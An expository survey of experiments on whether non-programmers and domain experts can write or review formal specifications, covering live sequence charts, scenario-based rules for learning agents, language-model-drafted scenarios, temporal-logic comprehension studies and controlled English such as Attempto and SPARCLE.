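Harel expects non-programmers to succeed with live sequence charts because the charts match the way people explain procedures. Most programming languages organize a program by object, so a programmer writes down everything the patient record does, then everything the nurse's screen does. Someone explaining a procedure to a colleague instead tells a story that moves from one object to the next, and then adds the exceptions. A chart holds one such story, and a new chart can add an exception without changes to the old ones. In Gordon and Harel's 2014 example, a family wants the shades to come down when the television is on and it is too bright outside, but not when the children are home.

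In 1978 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in ordinary language, saying that formal symbols are a convenience rather than a burden. Gordon and Harel reply that a well-chosen restricted language can avoid the trouble he predicted. They concede that it will suit only people who are willing to master it, resolve ambiguities and understand how faults occur. They also expect writers to need help covering all the possibilities, and say that someone still has to develop ways to teach the method to non-programmers.

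Even if the argument about stories is right, it concerns the form of a description, not its completeness. The colonoscopy surgeons also told a story from start to finish, but left out most of the decisions. The family's wish about the shades leaves open whether the shades should go up again when the children come home.

Limited evidence suggests that live sequence charts change how people think about a system. For *Scenario-Based Programming, Usability-Oriented Perception*, Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2014) interviewed seven graduate students in a course that Harel taught. Each had built one project with live sequence charts and one with statecharts, an earlier notation of Harel's that describes a system object by object. The researchers sorted the students' remarks by whether they took a user's or a programmer's viewpoint. Remarks about the sequence charts were split about evenly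 between the two, while remarks about the statecharts and about a separate programming task more often took the programmer's. One student described a chart project by imagining a leopard chasing its prey. On the programming task, the same student talked about databases and had to be asked about the user interface.

All seven were master's or doctoral students in computer science. Two had first degrees in biology or bioinformatics, which makes them the closest to domain experts in this literature, but the group's main experience was in programming languages such as C++ and Java. The study examined only the students' viewpoint and did not evaluate whether that viewpoint led to better charts.

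Testing programmers could make the method look worse than it is. Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Previous Programming Experience on the Learning of Scenario-Based Programming*, found that programmers misunderstood some of the new concepts and also distorted them so that they could keep using familiar patterns. A pharmacist would have no such habits to unlearn, but would also lack the programmer's habit of asking what happens in every other case. It is hard to guess which difference would matter more.

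### The 2012 pilot with twelve programmers

*Evaluating a Natural Language Interface for Behavioral Programming* (Gordon and Harel, 2012) is the most detailed comparison of ways to create charts. The participants were 12 programmers who already knew live sequence charts, most of them from a graduate course. They added behavior to a simple game that teaches letters and colors.

As a warm-up, each participant used four methods to make the same one-sentence chart, which displays "Hello World" when the user clicks a start button. Typing it in controlled English took an average of 5.25 minutes, demonstrating it took 5.3, and drawing the diagram took 7.6. Show and tell, which mixes typing with clicking, took 4. Only drawing was significantly slower than typing or show and tell. Participants could choose their method for the larger task that came next, and nine of the 12 preferred English. Two of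 the other three said they were unsure how to phrase the sentences.

Seven participants also programmed the larger task in Java. They averaged 29.6 minutes in Java and 25.7 with charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is still a respectable result for the charts, since the participants knew Java better, although they had practiced on the warm-up tasks before building the charts.

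The pilot measured only speed and preference. To save time, Gordon and Harel did not ask participants to run what they had made, and they say they therefore could not analyze errors. A participant who finished in 20 minutes would have counted as a success even if the game didn't work.

The instructions said that the player should click the button with the displayed letter and a button with the displayed color, but not in which order. Participants writing in English specified an order without thinking about it, by listing one click after the other. This affects correctness because a chart that lists the letter first accepts only that order, so a child who clicked the color first would get no credit.

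In Java, checking for two clicks took many lines of code, and three participants discussed the order of the clicks. Even so, the order mattered in all but one of the finished Java games too. Gordon and Harel blame the charts' tolerance of incomplete descriptions, which lets a writer avoid such questions. The Java results suggest that noticing the question is not always enough to get it right, even for trained programmers given a task described in a few sentences.

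### A paper about non-programmers, without any

*Evaluating Live Sequence Charts as a Programming Technique for Non-programmers* (Gordon and Harel, 2012) is mainly a proposal for a future study, though its title is easy to misread as describing results. The paper refers to "an exploratory experiment with non-programmers", but the participants it then describes are 10 programmers with between two and ten years of Java experience. "Non-programmers" is presumably a slip, because elsewhere the paper describes the same experiment as one on programmers.

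It is probably not independent evidence either. The four interfaces and the comparison with Java match the pilot above, and exactly 10 of that pilot's 12 participants had Java experience.

Most participants again preferred English, but the practical details are more useful than that result. The sessions lasted over three hours, and not everybody finished. Participants needed personal help while learning the English interface, even though all of them had already studied the charts in a course. Gordon and Harel expected non-programmers to need more time, and wanted a proper experiment to measure errors.

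### One novice and nineteen students

In *Behavioral Programming with a Subset of Natural Language*, Gordon-Kiwkowitz and Harel (2021) come closest to testing a beginner. They asked a novice programmer, a woman in her twenties who had just finished her first degree, to learn the controlled English from a website and a tutorial. After a week she could complete the task from the 2012 pilot. She then built a simple cell phone and a chess game, and eventually wrote systems with 20 requirements.

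That is encouraging, but she was one person, with some programming background and a week to work on it. Part of the work was also figuring out which behavior the English could not express. In the chess game, Java code calculated the possible locations of the pieces. A chess expert would want to specify how the pieces move, so the part that most needed domain knowledge was apparently still written in a programming language.

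The larger study had 19 computer science graduate students, all of whom had more than three years of programming experience and had taken advanced courses in software modeling. After a single three-hour class on the charts, 15 rated their understanding as "not so good". A week later, the students spent two to two and a half hours reading and extending a specification for a coffee machine.

One task was to make the machine show an error when a user asks for coffee and the machine can't serve it. Participants had to work out that this happens when the user has not yet put in three coins. Most wrote a rule for fewer than three coins. Others wrote a rule for any number other than three, so a user who put in four would also get an error. The two versions behave identically for zero to three coins, so a quick test would probably miss the difference. The paper calls some of the charts correct and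 others "almost correct" but doesn't count them, so we can't calculate an error rate.

Another participant first wrote that the panel should show an error if the dispenser cannot serve coffee. The software did not support that kind of condition, so the participant rewrote it to check whether the dispenser's status is "cannot serve coffee". The software accepts the new sentence, but the error will never appear unless another chart sets that status at the right moment.

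Participants did better in one respect on a harder task, which was to add a way to cancel an order and get the coins back. Most also tried to handle the problems that cancelling halfway through might cause, although the instructions hadn't asked them to. A complete specification depends on thinking of such cases, but programmers get a lot of practice at that.

When reading the specification, participants relied more on the diagrams than on the English. One said that the text alone was not enough and that "you must have the diagram in order to verify" that the software had understood it. Gordon-Kiwkowitz and Harel also conclude that controlled English is not formal enough by itself, and that writers have to check their sentences against the chart, which they are expected to understand.

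This undercuts the original promise of play-in, which Harel and Marelly offered to people who were unfamiliar with the charts or didn't want to work with a formal language. If the English is safe only for someone who can read the chart, the pharmacist still has to learn the formal language. Play-out might avoid this problem, since trying the coffee machine with four coins requires no knowledge of charts. But the participants had no time to run the rules they had added in English, and Gordon-Kiwkowitz and Harel left the play-out parts of the session for a later publication.

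No test with doctors, lawyers or other domain experts seems to have followed. *Teaching Scenario-Based Programming* (Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot course for high school students majoring in computer science.

### Scenario rules for learned agents

Much recent work has moved from diagrams to code. Scenario-based programming, also called behavioral programming, still uses separate rules that run together, but each rule is a short program in a language such as Python. Before every event, each rule declares which events it requests, which it is waiting for and which it blocks. The computer then picks an event that at least one rule requests and no rule blocks. A standard example has one rule that requests hot water, one that requests cold water, and a third that keeps the temperature steady by blocking two hot pours in a row.

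Researchers have used such rules to restrain agents that learn by trial and error. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied one to Aurora, an agent that decides how fast to send data over a network. The researchers wrote a rule against raising the rate three times in a row and penalized the agent for each violation during training. With penalties below 2, the agent didn't follow the rule, and with penalties of 10 or more, it no longer learned its main job properly. The rule's wording doesn't specify how much the rule should count, so somebody had to decide that separately.

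Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, used a method that adjusts the weight of each rule automatically. They had trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map, and noticed that it wasted time in three ways: turning back and forth on the spot, turning the long way round, and turning away when the path to the target was clear. They wrote a rule against each behavior. When trained with all three rules, the robot reached its target without a collision about 95% of the time, compared with 87% without them.

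The researchers then used a verification program to check 60 networks trained without the rules and 60 trained with them. For each rule, the program could find a violation, prove that none was possible, or run out of time.

| Rule | Without rules in training: violation found / proved to comply / undecided | With rules in training: violation found / proved to comply / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turning | 60 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 38 / 0 |
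| No turns of more than 180 degrees | 51 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 41 / 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 34 / 17 |

Training with the rules clearly worked, but it did not guarantee that the agent would follow them. If a trained agent breaks a correctly written rule, the rule's author could easily think the rule was badly written.

The rules also interact. After a left turn, the rule against back-and-forth turning blocks right turns until the robot moves forward, and the 180-degree rule eventually blocks further left turns. A robot that has turned left through half a circle can then only drive forward without breaking a rule, even if something is in the way. In training, violations are penalized but not blocked, so the robot can still turn away, but software that strictly enforced both rules would prevent it from turning.

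Corsi and colleagues describe their method as a way to bring in the knowledge of subject-matter experts. However, they wrote the rules in the experiment themselves, and one of the limitations they list is that the method requires prior knowledge of scenario-based programming.

### Language models as drafters of scenarios

A language model might remove that limitation by writing the code. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) had GPT-4 and later Claude draft scenarios for a program that plays Connect4, a game in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. The developers listed the rules in plain English, asked the model whether any were missing, and had it write the code for one rule at a time, inspecting each piece before adding it. The finished program beat three existing Connect4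 programs.

The developers caught one of the model's misinterpretations by reading its code. They had described a player who names a column and always tries to place a disc there. The model wrote a rule that worked out the lowest free slot in the column and requested only that one. The developers wanted the rule to request every slot in it, because other rules already determined where the disc could land. They recognized the problem because they knew how the work was supposed to be divided among the rules. A Connect4 expert watching the game would probably have noticed nothing wrong, since the disc would still have landed in the right place. Berzack and Katz hope that domain experts will be able to interpret and verify what the model writes, but nobody without programming skills tried to do this.

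*From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code* (Ashrov, Yaacov and Katz, November 2026) describes strategies that the language model GPT-5.4 wrote for Taki, a card game in which players try to get rid of their cards. The researchers wrote the game's rules as scenarios, along with three sample strategies, such as playing a card that allows several discards before playing an ordinary one. They gave the model different amounts of this material and tested each resulting player in 10,000 games against an opponent that chose moves at random.

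With only the official rulebook, the model's player won 59.4% of its games. Adding the game rules as scenarios made no significant difference (59.8%). Adding the sample strategies as well raised the win rate to 62.5%, and when the model wrote its strategy directly as scenarios, its player won 64.9%. This would fit the idea that a model can get the rules from a document and benefits more from an expert's judgment about how to play. But the researchers generated only one player for each setup, so the differences may partly reflect luck, and they did not recruit Taki experts to supply that judgment.

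The model's scenarios also ran together with the existing ones without a crash or a deadlock. That makes the approach promising for software, but Ashrov and colleagues state that researchers still need to study how software engineers write, understand and review such scenarios.

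## Experiments on reading and checking formal specifications

A pharmacist who can't write a formal rule might still be able to check one written by an engineer or a language model. Many researchers who use temporal logic assume that people can do this. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules in temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, but none had tested this on anyone except the authors.

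### Judging the rules of a game

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, ran such a test in 2023. Most of their 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and the rest were formal methods researchers. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. Nobody took part as an expert in a profession, and the task required knowing only the rules of a game.

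In this version of capture the flag, a blue team had to reach a flag on a grid and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Participants saw a map and a rule that limited the paths blue could take. The rule was written in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to temporal logic, as in "eventually, between steps 5 and 20, the column number is above 3". Participants chose one of three answers: blue wins on every path that fits the rule, no path fits the rule, or blue loses on some path that fits the rule. Each person judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

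On average, participants got 45% right. Picking among the three answers at random would give 33%, so they did understand something. But because the rule was valid in half of the cases, a person who always answered "valid" without reading anything would have scored about 50%.

Each rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text, or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but neither the format nor the length of the rule significantly affected their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28), though their scores varied a lot.

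More often than not, participants judged a rule valid, even when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to accept invalid specifications "affirmation bias". They suspect that many participants looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. In a hospital, wrongly approving a bad rule would be more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a good one, because the bad rule would go into use, whereas the rejection would cause some extra work.

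Asking reviewers how sure they are would not help much. Participants were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether or not they were right.

### One item, step by step

The following item is invented, in the style of a later experiment with a simpler game. A blue player wins by reaching a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one space of a red player, who stands still. Blue starts in column 1, row 5. The goal is in column 7, row 5, and red is in column 4, row 1. X is blue's column and Y is blue's row. The rule is:

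`ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 (Y > 2)`
`AND EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 7)`

Does every path that fits this rule win?

1. The "always" part keeps blue in row 3 or higher. Red is in row 1, so blue is always at least two rows away and safe.
2. Blue can walk straight along row 5 and reach the goal in six steps. This path stays above row 2 and ends in column 7, so it fits the rule and wins.
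3. Blue can also climb to row 8, walk to column 7 and stay there. This path fits the rule as well, but blue never reaches the goal and loses.

The rule is therefore invalid, and adding "AND Y = 5" to the "eventually" part would fix it. A reader who stops after the second step will answer "valid", even though the first two steps are correct and the reader may have understood every symbol.

To find the fault in the dosing rule, the pharmacist would likewise have to look for a harmful dose that the rule allows.

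### Making people show their work

If people approve rules too quickly, making them construct examples first might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested this idea in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024) with 55 people, again mostly from the general public. Participants judged ten rules, written with words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY instead of symbols, and answered only "valid" or "invalid".

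A control group judged whether rules were valid without drawing paths on the map. The other participants had to draw three paths that fit the rule and won before calling it valid, or one that fit the rule and lost before calling it invalid. For some of the participants who drew paths, the software rejected any path that broke the rule.

The control group got 62% right, the group that drew paths without feedback got 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback got 67%. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40, but the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

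The overall score was 65%, which sounds much better than the 45% of the year before. But with two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. A fairer comparison is how far a group got from guessing to a perfect score:

`(score - chance) / (100% - chance)`

| Experiment | Possible answers | Chance | Score | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | 33% | 45% | 18% |
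| Hurley and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 65% | 30% |

Some real improvement may remain, but it is hard to say what caused it, because the game was different and the rules were longer. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight participants who had given up, which probably raised the average.

The paths that people drew help explain why drawing them made so little difference. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to fit. When the rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that fit it than people who rightly rejected it. So some participants rejected a bad rule because of a counterexample that didn't count. Others drew three winning paths that fit the rule and wrongly approved it, although three winning paths cannot show that no losing path exists.

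One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If even that robot couldn't get tagged, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time.

Affirmation bias did not reappear in this experiment, where the validity of the rule had no significant effect on accuracy. Asking for a losing path may have made people look for one, but the control group did not have to draw anything. With only ten questions per person, the study could also have missed a moderate bias.

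### Programmers also approve wrong rules

The bias did show up in a larger experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*). Each participant saw ten short functions, each paired with a postcondition, a line of code that should be true of every result the function returns. Language models had written the postconditions, and half of them were wrong.

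Participants recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

The hardest error to spot was in the postcondition for a function that returns the elements two lists share, each only once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1. The faulty postcondition required both copies of the 1 from the first list, so it would have rejected the right result. Only 10% of the participants who saw the faulty version noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Participants could have found the error by trying a list with a repeated number.

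Most items also came with an English comment explaining the postcondition. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but even accurate ones did not. Comments that left out part of the condition led to significantly worse judgments than accurate ones, and made people more confident than having no comment. A programmer can compare the comment with the code, but a pharmacist who can't read the code would have only the comment, and might approve a rule that is different from the one the system follows.

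### How people misread temporal logic

In the game experiments, a participant could make a mistake by misunderstanding the rule or overlooking a path. Greenman and colleagues focused on misunderstandings. They began this work after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker explained temporal logic incorrectly and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Their study had four rounds:

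- In 2020, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for each other, which showed where people disagreed.
- In 2021, 57 students in the next year's course answered a selection of those questions.
- Later that year, 29 researchers who already knew temporal logic answered some of them.
- In 2022, 11 students answered similar questions while thinking aloud, so that the researchers could tell a slip from a wrong belief.

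They compiled a catalogue of typical errors from the answers. The table shows four of these errors, with counts from the 57 students, who together gave 285 translations in each direction.

| Error | Example | When translating logic into English | When translating English into logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring or adding "always" | Writing "x" for "x always holds" | 13 | 47 |
| Ignoring or adding "eventually" | Writing "x" for "x holds at some point" | 5 | 10 |
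| Misunderstanding "until" | Believing that "x until y" allows y never to happen | 26 | 2 |
| Right condition, wrong moment | Reading "if x then y" as "if x then y one step later" | 18 | 11 |

The missing "always" was the most common error in writing. Take the earlier constraint that staff must weigh every child they admit:

`always (if admitted then eventually weight)`

Without the first word, it becomes

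`if admitted then eventually weight`

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment, even though it still reads like the same requirement. Suppose the system starts on Monday, and a child arrives on Tuesday and goes home without being weighed. On Monday nobody has admitted the child, so the "if" part is false and the formula counts as satisfied, regardless of what happens on Tuesday. With "always", the formula also applies on Tuesday, and the missing weight violates it. English speakers rarely say "always" in such sentences because listeners supply it, and the students in the study did the same when they read formulas.

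Translating English into logic produced the most errors. The 57 students got 47% of these translations wrong, compared with 23% in the other direction. The researchers, who had worked with temporal logic before, did better but still got 28% and 15% wrong. These figures don't show how often people make errors in ordinary use, because Greenman and colleagues picked questions that had caused trouble. The students also couldn't test whether their formulas did what they wanted.

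Translating a formula into English doesn't require deciding whether it is the right formula, so people who can translate one may still need help checking a specification. Greenman and colleagues also asked whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula, and when Siu and colleagues reanalyzed those answers, they found signs of affirmation bias there too.

Training may reduce such errors. Some of the same researchers have since built an online tutor based on the misconceptions. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game for teaching people to read temporal logic, though its designers leave measuring how well players learn to future research.

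### Everyday reasoning in formal notation

*Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) examines how people read, write and reason about formal specifications. People made many of the same false inferences as they do in ordinary language, even though the notation makes the logic explicit.

According to Siu and colleagues, the participants in this line of research were computer scientists trained in Z, a notation that describes software with sets and logic. One of their errors was matching bias, or treating a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule. For example, someone checking that every child with a dose has a recorded weight might look through the records that contain a weight, even though only records without one can violate the rule.

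The more important result for domain experts is that, when a specification referred to things in the real world, participants relied on what they knew about those things instead of on the specification's text. A pharmacist knows that an old weight is useless for dosing a toddler, and might therefore read "recorded weight" as "recent weight" and approve the rule. The same knowledge could make the pharmacist think of toddlers and reject the rule. We can't tell from these studies which is more likely, because the participants were computer scientists, who have no comparable knowledge of dosing.

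Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. People sometimes cite a later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer as more hopeful. Students in a course on specification and verification scored 89% on recognizing the symbols of Z, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations, which do not define what happens in every case. Siu and colleagues point out that the 89% is for recall. Students scored lowest on incomplete operations, the task closest to noticing a gap in a specification.

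### Compliance rules in three languages

Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun at the University of Vienna studied notations that companies could use to check automatically whether they follow laws and internal policies. After testing how well people understand finished rules, they and two colleagues asked 215 computer science students, as stand-ins for software engineers, to write rules themselves (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019, *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*).

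Each student used one of three languages. The first was temporal logic. The second was a set of ready-made patterns, such as "a precedes b", which software translates into temporal logic. The third was an event language, in which a rule starts as satisfied or violated and its status changes when a certain sequence of events occurs. The students had a week to prepare and could use their notes.

The five tasks came from lending, surgery and building renovation. In the surgical task, patients had to be screened before any operation, surgeons could use keyhole or open surgery but not both, and nursing had to follow. Three experts took about half a year to grade the answers. The table shows the average score for whether the rules had the intended meaning.

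| Participants | Temporal logic | Patterns | Event language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's students | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| Students with at least a year's work in industry | 31% | 49% | 44% |

Patterns helped considerably. The designer of a pattern handles "until" once, and everyone else can then write "screening precedes surgery". But even with patterns, the students lost about half of the marks for meaning, although the tasks listed every activity they needed. Their grammar scores were higher, between 57% and 72%, so a tool that checks only whether a rule is well formed would have accepted many wrong rules.

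These students had more technical training than most pharmacists or loan officers but knew less about the fields involved. A surgeon would not have needed the surgical task explained, but the task description already contained the necessary facts, so a surgeon might not have found the formal part any easier.

### When readers do well

The best results come from experiments with Attempto Controlled English, a controlled natural language. In Kuhn (2009), *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, 15 people who were not experts in knowledge representation looked at small diagrams of people and objects, with arrows for relations such as who sees whom, and decided which of the ten sentences next to each diagram were true. They got almost no explanation of the language, but 85% of their decisions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Each decision took an average of 21 seconds.

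Four sentences caused many of the errors. One was a true "or" sentence for which "and" would have been more accurate, and many participants rejected it. Another had a false "if" part, which makes the sentence true in logic, but many people would not consider it true in English. The other two contained "nothing but". Participants thought that someone who buys nothing but presents must buy at least one, while in logic the phrase also covers someone who buys nothing. Without these four sentences, 92% of the decisions were correct.

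Kuhn later compared Attempto with a simplified version of Manchester OWL, a standard notation for ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field). Safwat and Davis (2014), in *A Brief State of the Art of CNLs for Ontology Authoring*, report that people were about 5% more accurate with Attempto and needed 4.7 minutes less to learn it and complete the test. The paper describes the participants only as "users".

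Attempto's advantage was larger against programming notations. *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language* (2013) had 20 students and graduates in software engineering judge statements about diagrams of software components. They averaged 9.0 out of 10 with Attempto, 7.1 with the logic programming language Prolog and 6.1 with SOUL, a related language for describing code. Guessing would give 5. They were also faster with Attempto.

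English helped so much here but made no difference in the game of capture the flag most likely because the tasks were different. Kuhn's diagrams showed everything there was to know about one situation, so a participant who understood the sentence only had to compare it with the diagram. In the game, participants had to consider every path the rule allowed, and clearer wording doesn't help people search through hundreds of paths.

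If this is right, the pharmacist should judge individual cases and let software do the searching. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that works much like TiCoder, except that the user judges sequences of events and the result is a temporal logic formula. In one example, the user knows what a robot should do but can't write the formula. The software finds it after 16 such judgments, including two at the start, and a hint in plain English that a delivery should follow each pickup. Without the hint, it needs 20. Methods like this usually assume that the user knows the right answer for every sequence, which may not be true of a pharmacist who has never considered the case. (Writing rules in controlled English is also considerably harder than reading them.)

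### Pilots and tables

The favorable evidence closest to real domain experts is much older and does not come from an experiment. In the late 1970s, the US Naval Research Laboratory rewrote the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. David Parnas, Kathryn Heninger and their colleagues put many of the requirements into tables instead of prose or long formulas. Parnas later recounted that pilots could read the tables and found many errors in them.

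A table for the pharmacist's rule might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Patient | Weight recorded in the last three months | Only an older weight | No weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | May suggest a dose | Ask for a new weight | Ask for the weight |
| 16 or 17 | May suggest a dose | | |
| 18 or over | May suggest a dose | May suggest a dose | May suggest a dose |

The two empty cells are gaps in the specification, and readers can see them without training in logic. They can also check the rule one cell at a time, as nine smaller questions about particular kinds of patients. This makes the task more like Kuhn's than like capture the flag. But someone still has to choose the rows and columns. If nobody thinks to separate recent weights from old ones, the table will look complete even though it has no cell for the toddler.

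In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson and her colleagues specified TCAS II, a system that warns pilots about possible collisions. They replaced logical formulas with tables when the formulas became too hard to read.

These reports show that experts can find errors in a formal document about their own work. They don't show how reliably experts do this, because nobody knows how many errors the pilots missed, and the accounts come from the people who designed the tables. The pilots also had help from the engineers who wrote the document, and they had weeks or months to check it, rather than an hour.

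However, the pilots knew what the aircraft should do, and a mistake could have killed them or their colleagues. Most of the laboratory participants knew less about their task and had less at stake. Those in the game experiments had just learned the rules, and a wrong answer could lose them only some of their pay. Hurley and colleagues write that people who know the field would be more useful participants, but that testing them would require a better-defined task.

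A laboratory task needs one right answer. In capture the flag, the blue team either wins or loses, so the researchers could score every judgment. For a dosing rule, two experienced pharmacists might disagree about whether a weight recorded three months ago is recent enough, and an experimenter would have to decide whose judgment counts. The laboratory studies therefore measure whether people can work out the consequences of a rule when the goal is already clear, but not whether an expert reading a rule will realize that the goal itself was incomplete. Knowledge of the field may help most with noticing such gaps.

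Hurley and colleagues also suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose training includes looking for cases that satisfy the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. These professionals might do better than formal methods experts, who differed from other participants in the 2023 experiment mainly in being more confident.

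## Experiments on writing rules in controlled English

Kuhn's participants understood Attempto Controlled English after almost no explanation, but they only had to read it. To write in it, they would have had to know which English sentences the language allows and what single meaning it gives each one.

### A vocabulary, a grammar and fixed meanings

Attempto started at the University of Zurich in the 1990s as a way for specialists to write software requirements in the terms of their own field. In *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, Fuchs and Schwitter say that writers need training but no expertise in formal methods.

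Function words such as "every", "if" and "not" are built in. Writers add the nouns and verbs of their field, and for each noun they enter its gender, its number and whether it is countable. The software has no information about what these words mean, so if the pharmacist uses "dose" for a single tablet in one rule and for the daily total in another, the parser will not detect the difference. Fuchs and Schwitter leave such choices to the users, who "bear the consequences".

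The grammar allows only simple statements in the present tense, which writers can join with words such as "and", "or" and "if ... then". There is no "else", so the opposite case needs a separate sentence, which writers can leave out. The early version also banned modal verbs, including "must", because Fuchs and Schwitter took them as a sign that the writer did not clearly understand the situation. The pharmacist would have had to write that the assistant "does not suggest" a dose, and could not have said directly that it may suggest one. Later versions accept some modal verbs.

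Ordinary grammar still leaves many sentences, such as "Every nurse enters a weight," with several readings, so the language also needs rules for choosing one. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* set these out.

1. The parser finds "nurse" and "weight" in the vocabulary as nouns, and "enters" as a verb that takes an object.
2. It identifies "every nurse" as the subject and "enters a weight" as what the subject does.
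3. "Every" makes a claim about all nurses, and the claim extends to the end of the sentence.
4. "A" means that there is at least one. It comes after "every", so the parser looks for a weight separately for each nurse.

The result in logic is

`for every x: if nurse(x), then there is a y: weight(y) and enters(x, y)`

Two nurses may therefore enter different weights. The sentence also doesn't specify whose weight they enter or when, and the translation leaves both unspecified.

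### Legal sentences with the wrong meaning

Because the interpretation rules always pick one reading, the parser can accept a sentence and give it a meaning its author did not intend. In the table below, the card example comes from Fuchs and Schwitter, and the hospital examples are invented to fit the published rules.

| Sentence | Meaning in Attempto | What the author probably meant | How to write that |
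|---|---|---|---|
| A child has a weight. | At least one child has a weight. | All children have one. | Every child has a weight. |
| A pharmacist checks every dose. | One and the same pharmacist checks all the doses. | Each dose gets a check from some pharmacist. | For every dose a pharmacist checks the dose. |
| The customer enters a card with a code. | "With a code" describes how the customer enters the card. | The card carries a code. | The customer enters a card that carries a code. |
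| If a patient is young or is frail and has no weight then the assistant rejects the request. | The assistant rejects requests for all young patients, and for frail ones without a weight. | It rejects requests for young or frail patients, but only if they have no weight. | Put a comma before "and". |

Every sentence in the first column is legal, so the parser reports no errors. In the last row, a comma determines whether a young patient with a valid weight on record can get a dose.

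Pronouns cause similar trouble. In a specification for a cash machine (SM) in the same paper, the customer enters "a card and a numeric personal code". The specification then continues: "If it is not valid then SM rejects the card." A reader could easily take "it" to mean the card, but under the rules it refers to the most recent noun that fits, which is the code, so a customer with an expired card and the right code would pass this check.

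The Attempto software prints a paraphrase to show writers how it has interpreted a sentence, and they either accept it or rewrite the sentence. But for the card with a code, the paraphrase is the original words with curly brackets around "enters a card with a code". Someone who knows the convention will see that the software has attached "with a code" to the verb. A pharmacist might see only a correct copy of the sentence and approve it. English comments did not help the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, so it would be risky to assume that a paraphrase is enough.

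### Why writing is harder than reading

Most sentences in controlled English look like ordinary English to a reader, but a writer has to follow restrictions that rule out most ordinary English. Knowing English well does not help anyone guess these restrictions. In Attempto, for example, "John sees his wife" has to be written as "John sees his own wife", "looks up an entry" has to be written as "looks-up an entry", and a passive sentence has to name who did the action.

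Training can teach domain experts to write rules in controlled English, but those who write rules only occasionally will forget what they learned. A hospital pharmacist, for example, might revise an AI assistant's rules twice a year.

Predictive editors avoid the problem by offering only words that can grammatically come next. After "every", the editor lists nouns. After "every nurse", it offers verbs and words such as "who" that begin a longer description. The writer can't produce an ungrammatical sentence and doesn't have to memorize the grammar. But the editor doesn't prevent errors of meaning, so the pharmacist could still write "A pharmacist checks every dose."

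Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, designed a controlled English called Rabbit so that specialists in subjects such as hydrology could help write ontologies. Editing software called ROO guides them. Rabbit is promising for writing the pharmacist's definitions, such as who counts as a child. But sentences in an ontology describe what things are and how they relate, so even specialists who wrote them perfectly might struggle to write a rule about what an assistant must do and when.

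### SPARCLE and the people who write privacy policies

IBM tried a looser approach with SPARCLE, a tool for writing rules about who in an organization may use personal data. Policy authors type ordinary English, guided by a short description of what a rule should contain. A parser picks out the parts it recognizes and puts them in a form the author can correct. Authors can instead build a rule by choosing each part from a list, and the software writes the English.

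A privacy rule in SPARCLE has four required elements and two optional ones. One example in Karat, Karat and colleagues (2005), in *Designing Natural Language and Structured Entry Methods for Privacy Policy Authoring*, breaks down as follows:

- User: a medical researcher
- Action: may read
- Data: protected health information
- Purpose: for medical research
- Condition (optional): if the patient has explicitly authorized the release
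- Obligation (optional): and the patient hears about it within 90 days

Karat and colleagues describe all 109 participants in the project's four steps as target users, but only 22 were domain experts who tried out the prototype. *Designing a Privacy Management Tool* (Brodie, Karat and Karat, 2005) reports that these 22 created, implemented or audited privacy policies at work and used the prototype in guided sessions. Another 51 people, from companies and governments, answered an email survey, and 13 of them also gave interviews. The remaining 36 took part in the laboratory test, and none had ever written a privacy policy.

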